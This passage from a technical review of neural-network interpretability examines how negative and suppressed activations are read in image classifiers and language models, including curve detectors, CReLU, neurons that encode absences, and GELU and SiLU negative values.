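- seven distractors, which activated the feature only modestly but produced strong activity in the layer as a whole

The participant first picked the image they thought activated the feature most, then the one they thought activated it least from the remaining eight. They learned the correct answers after every trial and finished all 15 trials for one layer before starting another.

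Participants identified the highest-activating image well in all three layers. They were significantly better at identifying the lowest-activating image in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). People could therefore tell what most of these features responded to, but in later layers they could not easily work out the opposite of a feature.

This counts against the assumption that low values in later layers represent opposing features, though the evidence is indirect for single neurons. A cluster centre is defined as a direction in which many images produce activity, so its high end is likely to be meaningful, but nothing in the method makes its low end likely to be meaningful too. Hamblin and colleagues reported seeing the same shift from related to arbitrary pairs in individual neurons, but they didn't test this with participants.

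The task also can't show whether a feature's lowest-activating images resemble one another. They might all show fishing boats, for example, even if no one could guess this from six pictures of dogs.

### A curve detector and the curves that suppress it

Some neurons beyond the first layer have something like an opposite. The best-studied case is neuron 379 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, which *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examines in detail. The neuron responds to curves of one orientation across a wide range of sizes, colours and textures.

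Its average pre-activation across the dataset is about −200, and it has a positive value in only 11 percent of cases. The researchers sampled images across the whole range:

| Pre-activation | What the images tend to show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves of the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | straight lines or no curve, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
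| Strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees off |

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's values, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The categories separated cleanly along the neuron's range.

At the level of the pre-activation, this is close to what the sign assumption predicts, including that images without curves fall in the middle. However, orientation is circular, and the "opposing" category includes curves rotated by 50, 90 or 180 degrees. Only those rotated by 180 degrees bend the opposite way. A moderately negative value is also poor evidence of an opposing curve. The average patch is at −200 and clear curves are rare in photographs, so most negative values probably come from patches with no clear curve.

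ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The next layer can still receive information about an opposing curve, because mixed3b has ten curve neurons whose preferred orientations together cover almost the full circle. A curve that suppresses neuron 379 therefore tends to give one of the other nine a positive value.

Suppression seems to make the neuron more selective. Cammarata and colleagues found that curve detectors in the two curve layers before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, an effect they call an echo. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. Negative weights from detectors of the opposing curve would explain this, since they would cancel the small positive contribution of an echo.

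### Two neurons for one axis

The pairs of opposite filters that Shang and colleagues found in AlexNet's first layer divide the work in the same way. The researchers measured how opposite the filters in each pair were by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two filters in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. They repeated the procedure with random filters for comparison.

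In AlexNet's first layer, the similarities were much more negative than those of the random filters. They moved gradually towards zero over the next four layers, which suggests that fewer and fewer filters had an opposite.

Shang and colleagues then changed the activation function so that a single filter could pass on both signs. Their concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, outputs two numbers:

CReLU(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(−z))

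CReLU turns a pre-activation of 2 into (2, 0) and a pre-activation of −2 into (0, 2). When another image classifier was trained with CReLU in its first four layers, the filters in those layers did not form pairs, and their similarities matched those of random filters. This is good evidence for the hypothesis that ReLU causes the pairing.

The effect on accuracy also depended on the layer. On ImageNet, the original network's first answer was wrong for 41.8 percent of images. Using CReLU in the first four layers reduced this error rate to 39.8 percent, while using it in the first nine reduced it only to 40.2 percent, even though this added more weights. Keeping negative values was therefore most useful in the early layers, where opposite pairs are common. Replacing ReLU in the first four layers with the absolute value, which keeps the size of z but discards its sign, gave an error rate of 41.1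 percent.

Even when the network receives both ends, it doesn't treat them as plus and minus on one scale. With output weights u for the positive part and v for the negative part, a CReLU filter contributes

ReLU(z)·u + ReLU(−z)·v

If v equaled −u, this would simplify to z·u, a single signed signal. Shang and colleagues compared the two sets of weights in seven layers and found average correlations of only 0.13 to 0.46, slightly higher than for unmatched filters. The next layer uses light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges in largely different ways, though a person may see them as opposites.

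Sparse autoencoders with one-sided latents contain similar pairs. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found a small but significant number of pairs of nearly opposite directions in the vision model DINO, such as "left" and "right" or "white" and "black". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found such pairs in language models, mostly among latents that are active on a large share of inputs.

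A possible reason is that the second unit is only worth having for common features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the best one-sided autoencoder mathematically and concludes that a quantity needs two opposite latents if it is usually non-zero, but only one if it is zero more than half the time. The result concerns autoencoders, but the same reasoning might explain why opposite filters become less common in deeper layers, since nearly every photograph is full of edges but few contain a dog's snout.

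### Low ends with a meaning of their own

For some units, the lowest-activating images share a theme that isn't the opposite of the theme in the highest-activating images. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, a 2015 paper on "positive classes" and "negative classes", gives early examples from the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet. One unit separated animals from artificial objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Other units had no obvious theme.

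Animals and artefacts are arguably opposites, but a bird is not the opposite of a dog. "Negative" also means only that a unit is off here. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* reports that the units were on 42 percent of the time, far more often than typical ReLU neurons in AlexNet. A unit that is on about half the time splits images into two large groups, so the images that leave it off are more likely to have something in common.

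The most thorough recent study of lowest-activating images suggests the same thing, though it concerns biological neurons. Karantzas and colleagues recorded neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 and V4, and trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's response to an image. They then used these networks to screen 1.2 million photographs. A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, but many fire steadily while the animal looks at a grey screen, and an image can reduce their firing below that baseline.

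The researchers focused on neurons that respond in a graded way to many images. According to a model of human similarity judgements, each neuron's ten lowest-activating images resembled one another about as closely as its ten highest-activating images did. This similarity was statistically significant in 281 of 315 such neurons in V1 and in all 168 in V4. The features that suppressed a neuron seemed unrelated to those that excited it. In V4, for instance, one combination of colour and texture might excite a neuron, while a quite different feature, such as a contour, might suppress it.

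An image's similarity to the highest-activating images and its similarity to the lowest-activating images both helped to predict how these V4 neurons would respond. Together they explained on average 23 percent of the variation in the neurons' predicted responses, while similarity to random images explained 4 percent. For neurons that respond strongly to only a few images, similarity to the lowest-activating images added almost nothing. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) argues from these results that the highest-activating images alone show half of what a graded neuron encodes.

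Most of these results come from models of neurons and apply only partly to ReLU networks. A brain neuron with a high baseline can transmit a drop in its activity, but a ReLU neuron can do this only if its pre-activation starts above zero. The curve detector's average pre-activation is −200, so it is much more like the selective brain neurons, for which the low end of the activity range hardly mattered.

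### Images that excite and suppress a neuron at once

If a ReLU network can't use large negative values, its negative weights must have some other purpose. Hamblin and colleagues ask how a banana neuron avoids responding to a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved. The table gives invented numbers for such a neuron, with a bias of zero:

| Image | Excitation | Suppression | Pre-activation | ReLU output | Output without suppression |
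|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Duck's bill | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest-activating image | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The negative weights don't change the neuron's output on the lowest-activating image, which would have been 0 anyway. Without them, though, the duck's bill would have activated the neuron as strongly as a banana. Hamblin and colleagues call images like the duck's bill "maximally tense" and argue that they explain suppression better than the lowest-activating images do. The pre-activation alone can't identify them, since it is close to zero for both the duck's bill and the blank wall.

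To find them, the researchers calculate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the neuron's value:

Sᵢ = (∂f/∂hᵢ) · hᵢ

Here f is the neuron's pre-activation, hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the earlier layer, and ∂f/∂hᵢ is how fast f changes as hᵢ increases. The excitation E⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, and the suppression E⁻ is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. A maximally tense image has large values of both.

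The method depends on f being approximately E⁺ − E⁻. For the layer directly before the neuron, ∂f/∂hᵢ is a weight, so E⁺ − E⁻ differs from f only by the bias. For earlier layers, the match is approximate. Hamblin and colleagues compared the two quantities for the final class scores of several classifiers and found an almost perfect correlation for most layers. The correlation did not hold when they traced contributions back to the pixels, and it was much weaker in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values.

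For the curve detector, the calculation separated images that the neuron's output alone could not distinguish. Patches of uniform colour produced almost no excitation or suppression. Some tense images contained a preferred curve in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, excitation and suppression came from the same spot, and the researchers found it harder to tell what caused each.

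They therefore used optimisation to generate one image from the positive contributions and another from the negative ones. They checked the method on 20 randomly chosen neurons in each of five layers, and the images excited and suppressed the neurons as intended.

### Superposition can look like suppression

Features that have nothing to do with a neuron can produce the mixture of positive and negative contributions seen in a tense image, so the image doesn't prove that one pattern excites the neuron and another inhibits it. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks whose correct calculation they knew in advance.

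The first network had to output the absolute values of six numbers, which were almost always zero in training. It can do this perfectly with two ReLU neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This takes 12 hidden neurons, and in a network of that size each input contributed only to its own output. The researchers also trained versions with 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons, which had to store the numbers in superposition. In these, a single non-zero input also made positive and negative contributions to the other five outputs. The positive and negative contributions largely cancelled, so the answers were still good when only one input was active. Someone looking only at the contributions would conclude that the input both excited and suppressed outputs it was irrelevant to.

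The second network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. This function does require suppression. One way to calculate it for inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1 is

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

When only one input is on, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. When both are on, it is 2 − 2 = 0, because the second neuron cancels the first. When the network had enough hidden neurons for six such pairs, tense inputs revealed this cancellation. With fewer neurons, there was also excitation and suppression between unrelated pairs, so the excitation and suppression within each pair no longer stood out.

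In a real classifier, nobody knows the correct calculation in advance. Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that interference from superposition should affect many neurons at once, so they checked whether different neurons had the same tense images, meaning images with large positive and negative contributions. They took 20 random neurons per layer of InceptionV1 and divided the number of different images selected for them by the total number of selections. A ratio of 1 means that no two neurons shared an image. The ratio was close to 1 in every layer for the highest-activating images, but it fell substantially in the deeper layers for the tense images.

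Many of the shared images showed a single obvious subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The researchers take this as a sign of superposition, since such simple images are unlikely to contain many different features. These images may instead produce strong activity throughout the preceding layer, which would increase both the positive and the negative contributions to almost any neuron. Either way, a large negative contribution in a deep layer isn't enough to show that a neuron has learned to reject what the image contains. Hesse and colleagues used a more direct test, inserting patches into images and measuring whether the neuron's activation fell.

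## Vision neurons that respond when something is missing

Because superposition can also produce large negative contributions, Hesse and colleagues define suppression by an intervention, which adds a concept to an image and leaves everything else the same. Let x be the rest of the image, and let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is missing. The neuron f encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if

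f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

The context matters because a spaniel's snout might lower a neuron's activation in a picture of a red dog but make no difference in a picture of a lorry, where the activation is already 0. The definition also counts any family of input patterns with the same effect on the neuron as a concept, whether or not a person could name it.

### Building a neuron that encodes an absence

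Hesse and colleagues prove that ordinary networks can contain neurons that respond when a concept is missing. They construct one by giving a neuron a negative weight on a detector of the concept and a source of positive input. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the neuron's own bias.

Suppose s is 1 if an image contains a spaniel's snout and c is 1 if it contains a red coat. The table gives the pre-activations of two invented neurons, one that gets its positive input from the coat and one that gets it from a bias of 1.

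| Image | c − 2s | 1 − 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Red coat, no spaniel's snout | 1 | 1 |
| Red coat and spaniel's snout | −1 | −1 |
| Spaniel's snout only | −2 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

After ReLU, the neuron with the bias outputs 1 for a red setter, a lorry and an empty sky. Its positive value doesn't mean that any feature is present, so the first claim of the sign assumption is false for it. The neuron driven by the coat fits the claim better, because its value is positive only when a red coat is present. But someone who looked only at its highest-activating images would call it a red-coat detector and wrongly expect it to respond to a red spaniel.

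An average over the previous layer works much like a bias if every image contains plenty of detail, as most photographs do. Unlike a bias, though, the average changes when nearly all the inputs are zero.

Some networks don't need the negative weight. If a layer divides each value by the layer's total, a concept can suppress one unit by exciting the others. In a layer of two units with values of 3 each, both come out as 0.5. If a concept adds 6 to the second unit, the first falls to 3/12, or 0.25, even though its value before the division is still 3.

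### Suppressing concepts and opposites

Sometimes the concept that suppresses a neuron is the opposite of the one that activates it. Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand from the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how insects see motion. If R is the strength of rightward motion and L the strength of leftward motion, one output of the network is R − L and the other is (R + L)/2. With signals of strength 1, rightward motion alone gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and motion in both directions gives 0 and 1. Flies benefit from distinguishing these cases because an approaching predator creates motion in several directions at once.

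The R − L output is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion, so it fits two of the three claims. It doesn't fit the claim about zero, because a still scene and a scene with equal motion in each direction both give 0.

A spaniel's snout suppresses the setter neuron, but the two breeds aren't opposite ends of a scale. A scale has only two ends, and the same neuron could have negative weights from the snouts of twenty breeds. The absence of a spaniel's snout isn't a distinct feature either, since lorries and empty skies also lack one. To show that two concepts are opposites, researchers need evidence about what the concepts mean, which a fall in the neuron's value can't provide.

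The construction above assumes that a neuron can't pass on negative values. In an appendix, Hesse and colleagues also consider tanh and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. A neuron with either function can encode an absence without a positive input, because its value can be positive when the concept is present and negative when it is missing, or the other way round.

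For tanh, the two arrangements are the sign-reversed copies described earlier. Leaky ReLU isn't an odd function, so reversing its signs gives a different network, but later weights could still amplify its small negative outputs. The researchers leave the search for such neurons to future work. They warn that if a neuron's negative values mark presence, its highest- and lowest-activating images would swap roles. They regard GELU and SiLU as smooth versions of ReLU that can encode absences through the same construction.

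### A network that checks for a green pixel

Hesse and colleagues also trained a network, small enough to inspect completely, to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. They generated 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple, and added one green pixel to half of the images. The number of red, blue and purple pixels varied in the same way in both classes, so it did not help distinguish them.

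The network applied two filters to each pixel, passed the results through ReLU, combined them into two outputs and averaged each output over the image. It had no biases. Training such a small network didn't always succeed, so the researchers trained it five times and kept the best run.

In that run, one hidden channel responded to green and the other to red and blue. (A channel is the set of values that one filter produces across an image.) Their connections to the outputs had these signs:

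| Hidden channel | "Green pixel" output | "No green pixel" output |
|---|---|---|
| Green | positive | negative |
| Red and blue | negative | positive |

The "no green pixel" output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added one. So training had produced the construction described above, with the red and blue pixels providing the positive input.

A completely black image contains no green pixel, but both outputs are exactly 0 because the network has no biases and the image has no coloured pixels. The network can only respond to the absence of green when something else is present.

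Red and blue pixels lower the other output, "green pixel", although they contain no information about the answer. This encoded absence may substitute for the missing bias by supplying a fairly steady amount that a green pixel has to outweigh. Whatever the reason, a concept can suppress a neuron without being evidence against the class the neuron represents.

### Why standard methods miss the green pixel

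For the "no green pixel" output, standard feature visualisation finds patches with red and blue pixels, so the output looks like a detector for red and blue.

Attribution methods, which divide an output among the pixels of one image, have a similar problem. The researchers used Integrated Gradients, which compares an image x with a baseline x′, in this case an image of zeros. Pixel value i receives the attribution

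(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral averages the pixel's effect on the output f as the image is faded in from the baseline, and the first factor multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Where a green pixel is missing, the image is black, like the baseline, so the first factor is 0 and the attribution is also 0, however much the output depends on the pixel's absence.

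The baseline is meant to represent absence. Black is a sensible choice for these images because their background is black, but in a photograph a black area may be a shadow or a dark coat. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that all-zero baselines often have no sensible meaning, especially in medical images.

A third method, counterfactual explanation, looks for the smallest swap between two images that changes the network's answer. It finds the green pixel, but it doesn't show which of the network's outputs the pixel raises and which it lowers.

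### Two ways to reveal an encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues propose a small change to each of the first two methods. For attribution, they calculate the contributions to a class's output on images from other classes. The usual procedure overlooks concepts that suppress the output because they are rare in images of the class itself. When they calculated attributions for the "no green pixel" output on images with a green pixel, that pixel received a clear negative attribution.

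Feature visualisation here means finding the inputs that minimise the pre-activation. The lowest-activating patch for the "no green pixel" output contains the green pixel. For the motion detector, the lowest-activating patch for R − L shows leftward motion. The lowest value of (R + L)/2 is 0, which correctly indicates that none of the motion in the dataset suppresses that output.

Interpreting the results as encoded absences is new, but both calculations already existed. For example, some adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer, use the gradient of one class's output on an image of another class.

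Negative attributions don't prove an encoded absence, because attribution maps are noisy and the definition requires adding or removing the concept. The researchers therefore added the suspected concept directly to images in three of their experiments. Each time, the attributions became much more negative where they had placed it.

A more practical problem is that a classifier with 1,000 classes would need up to 1,000 attribution maps for each image. To avoid this, the researchers first found the ten lowest-activating patches for each channel of a large classifier and computed attributions only for the images containing those patches. Negative attributions in these images had an average magnitude of 178, compared with 112 in random images. The method therefore works on a small selection of images, though random images also contain a good deal of apparent suppression.

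### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested whether large image classifiers encode absences by pasting patches into ImageNet photographs. They studied the last convolutional layer of two ReLU networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and treated each channel's average over the image as one neuron's value.

For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and measured its average value before and after pasting a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. The patch was either random, one of those that activated the channel most, or one of the eight that activated it least. They ran a similar test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares called tokens and processes them much as a language model processes words.

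| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

The random patches lowered the average by about a tenth in both networks, while the least activating patches lowered it by about two-thirds in VGG19 and four-fifths in ResNet-50. The random patches had about equally abrupt edges, so the unnatural look of the edited images can't explain the difference. Larger patches had a greater effect. At 64 by 64 pixels, the least activating patches brought the averages down to −0.38 in VGG19 and −0.09 in ResNet-50. Patches from an earlier method, which describes neurons by logical formulas containing NOT, had almost the same effect as random ones.

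For ViT-B/16, the average activation is negative even for the highest-activating images, and the most activating patches lower it slightly. These odd results probably come from how the researchers measured activation. ViT's classification token hardly reacted to small patches, so they used a neuron's lowest value across all tokens instead.

A patch that excites the neuron raises its value at a few tokens, but the lowest value is usually at another token and doesn't change. The minimum can fall if a patch lowers the value at any token. The measure can therefore detect suppression but hardly any excitation, so the fair comparison is between −0.24 for the least activating patches and −0.18 for random ones.

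These ViT units may also not be neurons in the sense used here. There are 768 of them, which matches the width of the model's residual stream, while each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons. If the units are entries of the residual stream, their individual signs have no special meaning.

The researchers then counted the units for which the least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches. They found this difference in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. They concluded that most units encode absences.

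This is right by their definition, but a unit can easily meet that definition. Almost any neuron with some negative weights will have inputs that lower its value, and the researchers searched a large collection of photographs for the patches that lowered it most. These patches also lowered the value in other images, which the search did not guarantee. That result is good evidence that suppression is widespread, but it doesn't show that each channel responds to the absence of something a person could name.

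The size of the effect also varied between layers. The researchers repeated the test at one layer in each of ResNet-50's four main blocks:

| Block | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Suppression was strong in the first and last blocks and much weaker in between. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mostly build features from what is present, and that absences become useful again for choosing a class. They measured each layer's output before it was added to the values carried by the skip connection, so the full network may contain more suppression than the table shows.

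### Do encoded absences change the network's answer?

Hesse and colleagues tested whether lowering one channel's activation changes the final classification. They took the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, identified the most important channel for each one, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the image's border. The network changed its answer for 84 percent of the images, compared with 8 percent for random patches.

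Most of this effect may come from positive evidence rather than suppression, since a patch containing part of another animal is also evidence for that animal and could change the network's answer that way. The researchers therefore repeated the test while preventing any neuron's activation from rising above its value for the original image. The network then changed its answer for 8.2 percent of the images, compared with 3.5 percent when the patches were random.

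Suppression alone can therefore change an answer, but in this test the suppressing patches did so for only about one more image in twenty than random patches did. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches to suppress a single channel. Patches chosen to suppress several channels might have a larger effect.

### Dog breeds that suppress one another

To see what suppresses channels in ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues selected those that contributed at least 5 percent of the total attribution for some class. They compared each channel's most activating image patches from that class with its least activating patches from the whole dataset. Several channels responded to one animal and were suppressed by a similar one. For example, one channel important for recognising border collies was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

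The channel's least activating patches show a Leonberger, which a classifier might mistake for a border collie. This suggests that the channel's negative values don't represent the opposite of a collie. Suppression by similar classes could help the classifier tell them apart. The researchers suggest that it could also help when part of a dog is hidden, because a collie with a covered snout is easier to recognise if there is no sign of a Leonberger.

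The evidence is only qualitative. The researchers show three examples and don't count how many channels follow the pattern. They also chose three patches by hand from each set of eight to make the theme clearer. The full sets for two of the channels contain several concepts, which suggests these channels are polysemantic.

As a check, they classified the patches with the same ResNet-50. For each channel, the network assigned at least one patch to a class related to the one the channel was supposed to suppress. These classes included "German shepherd" and "squirrel monkey". This shows that some patches contain recognisable animals, but not that the network needs the suppression to distinguish the classes.

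Hesse and colleagues argue that so many matches between similar classes are unlikely to be a coincidence, given that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. But about 120 of those are dog breeds, so finding a dog among the least activating patches is less surprising. A stronger test would compare the number of such matches across all the channels with the number expected by chance.

The polysemantic channels also show the limits of treating each neuron as one concept. The researchers acknowledge that concepts may instead correspond to directions that combine many neurons. Their definition still works for a direction v if v · z replaces the neuron's value, where z is the list of the layer's pre-activations. The direction then encodes the absence of any concept whose presence lowers v · z. Finding directions with a clear meaning is a separate problem that they don't try to solve.

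### Coloured patches and skin cancer

An encoded absence can also make a classifier unreliable. In the ISIC collection of skin images, photographs of harmless lesions often include a coloured patch on the skin, while photographs of malignant ones usually don't. A classifier can use the patch as a shortcut, so Hesse and colleagues tested whether they could prevent this.

They exaggerated the problem by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained a version of ResNet-50 on 1,168 images, half of them benign, in three ways. One model had no correction. Another had a penalty for using the patch as evidence for "benign", and the last was also penalised for using it as evidence against "malignant":

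loss = classification error + λ · (|A_benign| + |A_malignant|)

The two A terms are the average attributions of the coloured patch to the two outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only benign images had patches, so A_malignant is computed on images of the other class, as in the green pixel experiment. When the presence penalty was used alone, it included |A_benign| twice to keep the total strength comparable.

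The table shows each model's average accuracy over five training runs:

| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence penalised | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence penalised | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased training data | not reported | 0.81 | not reported |

Without a penalty, the model's accuracy on images with no coloured patches was close to guessing. It labelled 99 percent of malignant lesions correctly but only 4 percent of benign ones, because it treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Its "malignant" output was therefore high partly because of something absent from the image, even though a coloured patch is not the opposite of a tumour.

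Penalising presence alone removed most of this shortcut. Adding the penalty for absence raised accuracy on images without patches from 0.77 to 0.81, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data. This gain is modest compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.03 for the model with both penalties). The gain was larger when the patches appeared on malignant images instead, with accuracy rising from 0.41 to 0.59.

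Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, but the results for malignant lesions suggest that some remains. With both penalties, the model identified 88 percent of malignant lesions in images without a patch and only 43 percent in images with one. The researchers also chose λ by testing on unbiased data, which someone with a biased dataset may not have.

In a second experiment, only half of the training images had the bias, and penalising absence again helped most when the patches were reversed. All three models scored 0.82 or 0.83 on images without patches, but with the patches reversed, accuracy was 0.41 without a penalty, 0.46 with the presence penalty and 0.64 with both the presence and absence penalties.

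## Small negative values in language models with GELU and SiLU

A concept that suppresses a ReLU neuron can lower its output only to zero. GELU and SiLU outputs can fall slightly below zero, so language models that use these functions constantly pass small negative numbers from layer to layer. In a small group of neurons, these numbers matter a great deal for grammar, though researchers long treated them as negligible.

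### Why these functions looked like ReLU

GELU, SiLU and ReLU nearly agree far from zero. For a pre-activation of 5, GELU returns almost exactly 5 and SiLU about 4.97. For −5, GELU returns practically 0 and SiLU about −0.03. Hendrycks and Gimpel presented GELU as a way to smooth a ReLU, and Elfwing and colleagues described SiLU as an "undershooting" version of a ReLU.

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found nearly the same function by automated search. Their program combined simple operations into candidate functions, trained a small image classifier with each one and kept the best. The best function they found was z · σ(βz), which they named Swish. It equals SiLU when β is 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. They recommended Swish partly because it is similar enough to ReLU that changing one line of code can substitute it for ReLU.

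Ramachandran and colleagues thought Swish's dip below zero was its most striking difference from ReLU. In a trained image classifier, a large share of the pre-activations lay between −5 and 0, which they took as a sign that the dip was important. This is weak evidence, because neurons can often output negative values without later layers using them. The paper's comparisons also included softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is smooth but never negative. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, three classifiers scored 76.0, 78.4 and 83.7 percent with softplus and 75.1, 78.0 and 83.9 percent with Swish. A network can evidently do well without negative activations, though one trained with them may still depend on them.

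Some studies of language models still counted only positive values, as is usual with ReLU. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) defined a GELU neuron's activation frequency as the share of its activations above zero. They looked for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same texts in several copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met their threshold for universality.

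These universal neurons usually had negative pre-activations, with an occasional very positive one. Gurnee and colleagues would expect this of a neuron that responds to one specific feature. Such a neuron is normally negative when its feature is absent, so a negative value isn't evidence of an opposing feature. The other neurons' pre-activations mostly followed a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that zeroing the universal neurons' outputs changed the model's predictions, while zeroing the other neurons' outputs changed them very little. But zeroing removes positive and negative outputs together, so it can't show whether the negative ones matter.

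### A lower pre-activation can give a higher output

The dip also makes negative outputs hard to interpret, because GELU and SiLU are not monotone: as the pre-activation rises, the output sometimes falls. Since GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), two quite different pre-activations can give the same result:

GELU(−0.33) ≈ −0.33 × 0.371 ≈ −0.122

GELU(−1.33) ≈ −1.33 × 0.092 ≈ −0.122

The second pre-activation is about four times the first in magnitude, but its multiplier is only about a quarter as large. As z falls below about −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum, the multiplier shrinks faster than the magnitude of z grows.

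| Pre-activation | 0 | −0.33 | −0.75 | −1.33 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU output | 0 | −0.122 | −0.170 | −0.122 | −0.004 |

SiLU behaves in the same way, with −0.5 and −2.5 both giving about −0.19.

Suppose a GELU neuron had positive pre-activations for praise and negative ones for criticism. A mildly critical review with a pre-activation of −0.75 would give an output of −0.17. A furious one at −3 would give −0.004, almost the same as a review with no opinion, so the strongest criticism would have almost no effect on the next layer.

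The dip lets a neuron distinguish a moderately negative pre-activation from a strongly negative one, which ReLU can't do. The difference between activations of −0.17 and −0.004 is small, but an output weight of 20 would increase it to about 3.3.

### Neurons that push similar inputs apart

Kong and colleagues tested whether language models use this negative range. Their three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. All three have gated neurons, in which a second factor multiplies the SiLU value, so a negative SiLU value doesn't always make the neuron's activation negative. The researchers also studied the Pythia models, which have ordinary GELU neurons.

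Kong and colleagues began by selecting neurons whose pre-activations had an unusual distribution. They ran Wikipedia text through a model, recorded each neuron's pre-activations, and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance between each neuron's distribution and a standard Gaussian. This distance is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They call the neurons with the largest distances Wasserstein neurons.

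In the models with smooth activation functions, these neurons departed from the Gaussian mainly on the negative side. Some neurons in OPT-1.3B, a language model with ReLU, also had unusual distributions, but less of the irregularity was on the negative side. One would expect this if training shapes negative values only in models where the next layer can receive them.

Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. The researchers measured this with a score they call mapping difficulty. For a pair of input vectors x₁ and x₂ with pre-activations y₁ and y₂, they calculated

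(|y₁ − y₂| / median output difference) ÷ (‖x₁ − x₂‖ / largest input distance)

and averaged the result over many random pairs. If two inputs are only a fifth as far apart as the most distant pair, but their pre-activations differ by twice the median, the ratio is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10.

The two measures select mostly the same neurons. In each layer of Llama, Kong and colleagues compared the top 1 percent by Wasserstein distance with the top 1 percent by mapping difficulty. Of the neurons on at least one list, 67 to 83 percent were on both. Selecting neurons by mapping difficulty also gave the same overall result in the main experiment.

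### Removing only the negative values

That experiment clamped the pre-activations a of the selected neurons:

a′ = max(a, 0)

SiLU turned each clamped value into 0, and nothing else in the model changed. A replacement value other than 0 might do more or less damage.

Kong and colleagues used two controls. In one, they clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, over ten trials. In the other, they clamped the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until the model's perplexity matched that of the main experiment. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens (words or word fragments).

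Clamping 2 percent of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5 percent doubled Qwen's. Clamping random neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from the top 1 percent of Wasserstein neurons, the researchers had to clamp about 50 percent of the neurons in Mistral and 20 percent in Qwen. For Llama, the paper gives 35 percent in one passage and 40 percent in another passage and a figure caption.

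So the negative values of a few neurons matter a lot. For a typical neuron, though, treating SiLU as ReLU is a reasonable approximation, since removing the negative values of a random 1 percent of a model's neurons has little effect.

### Grammar suffers most, but not equally in every model

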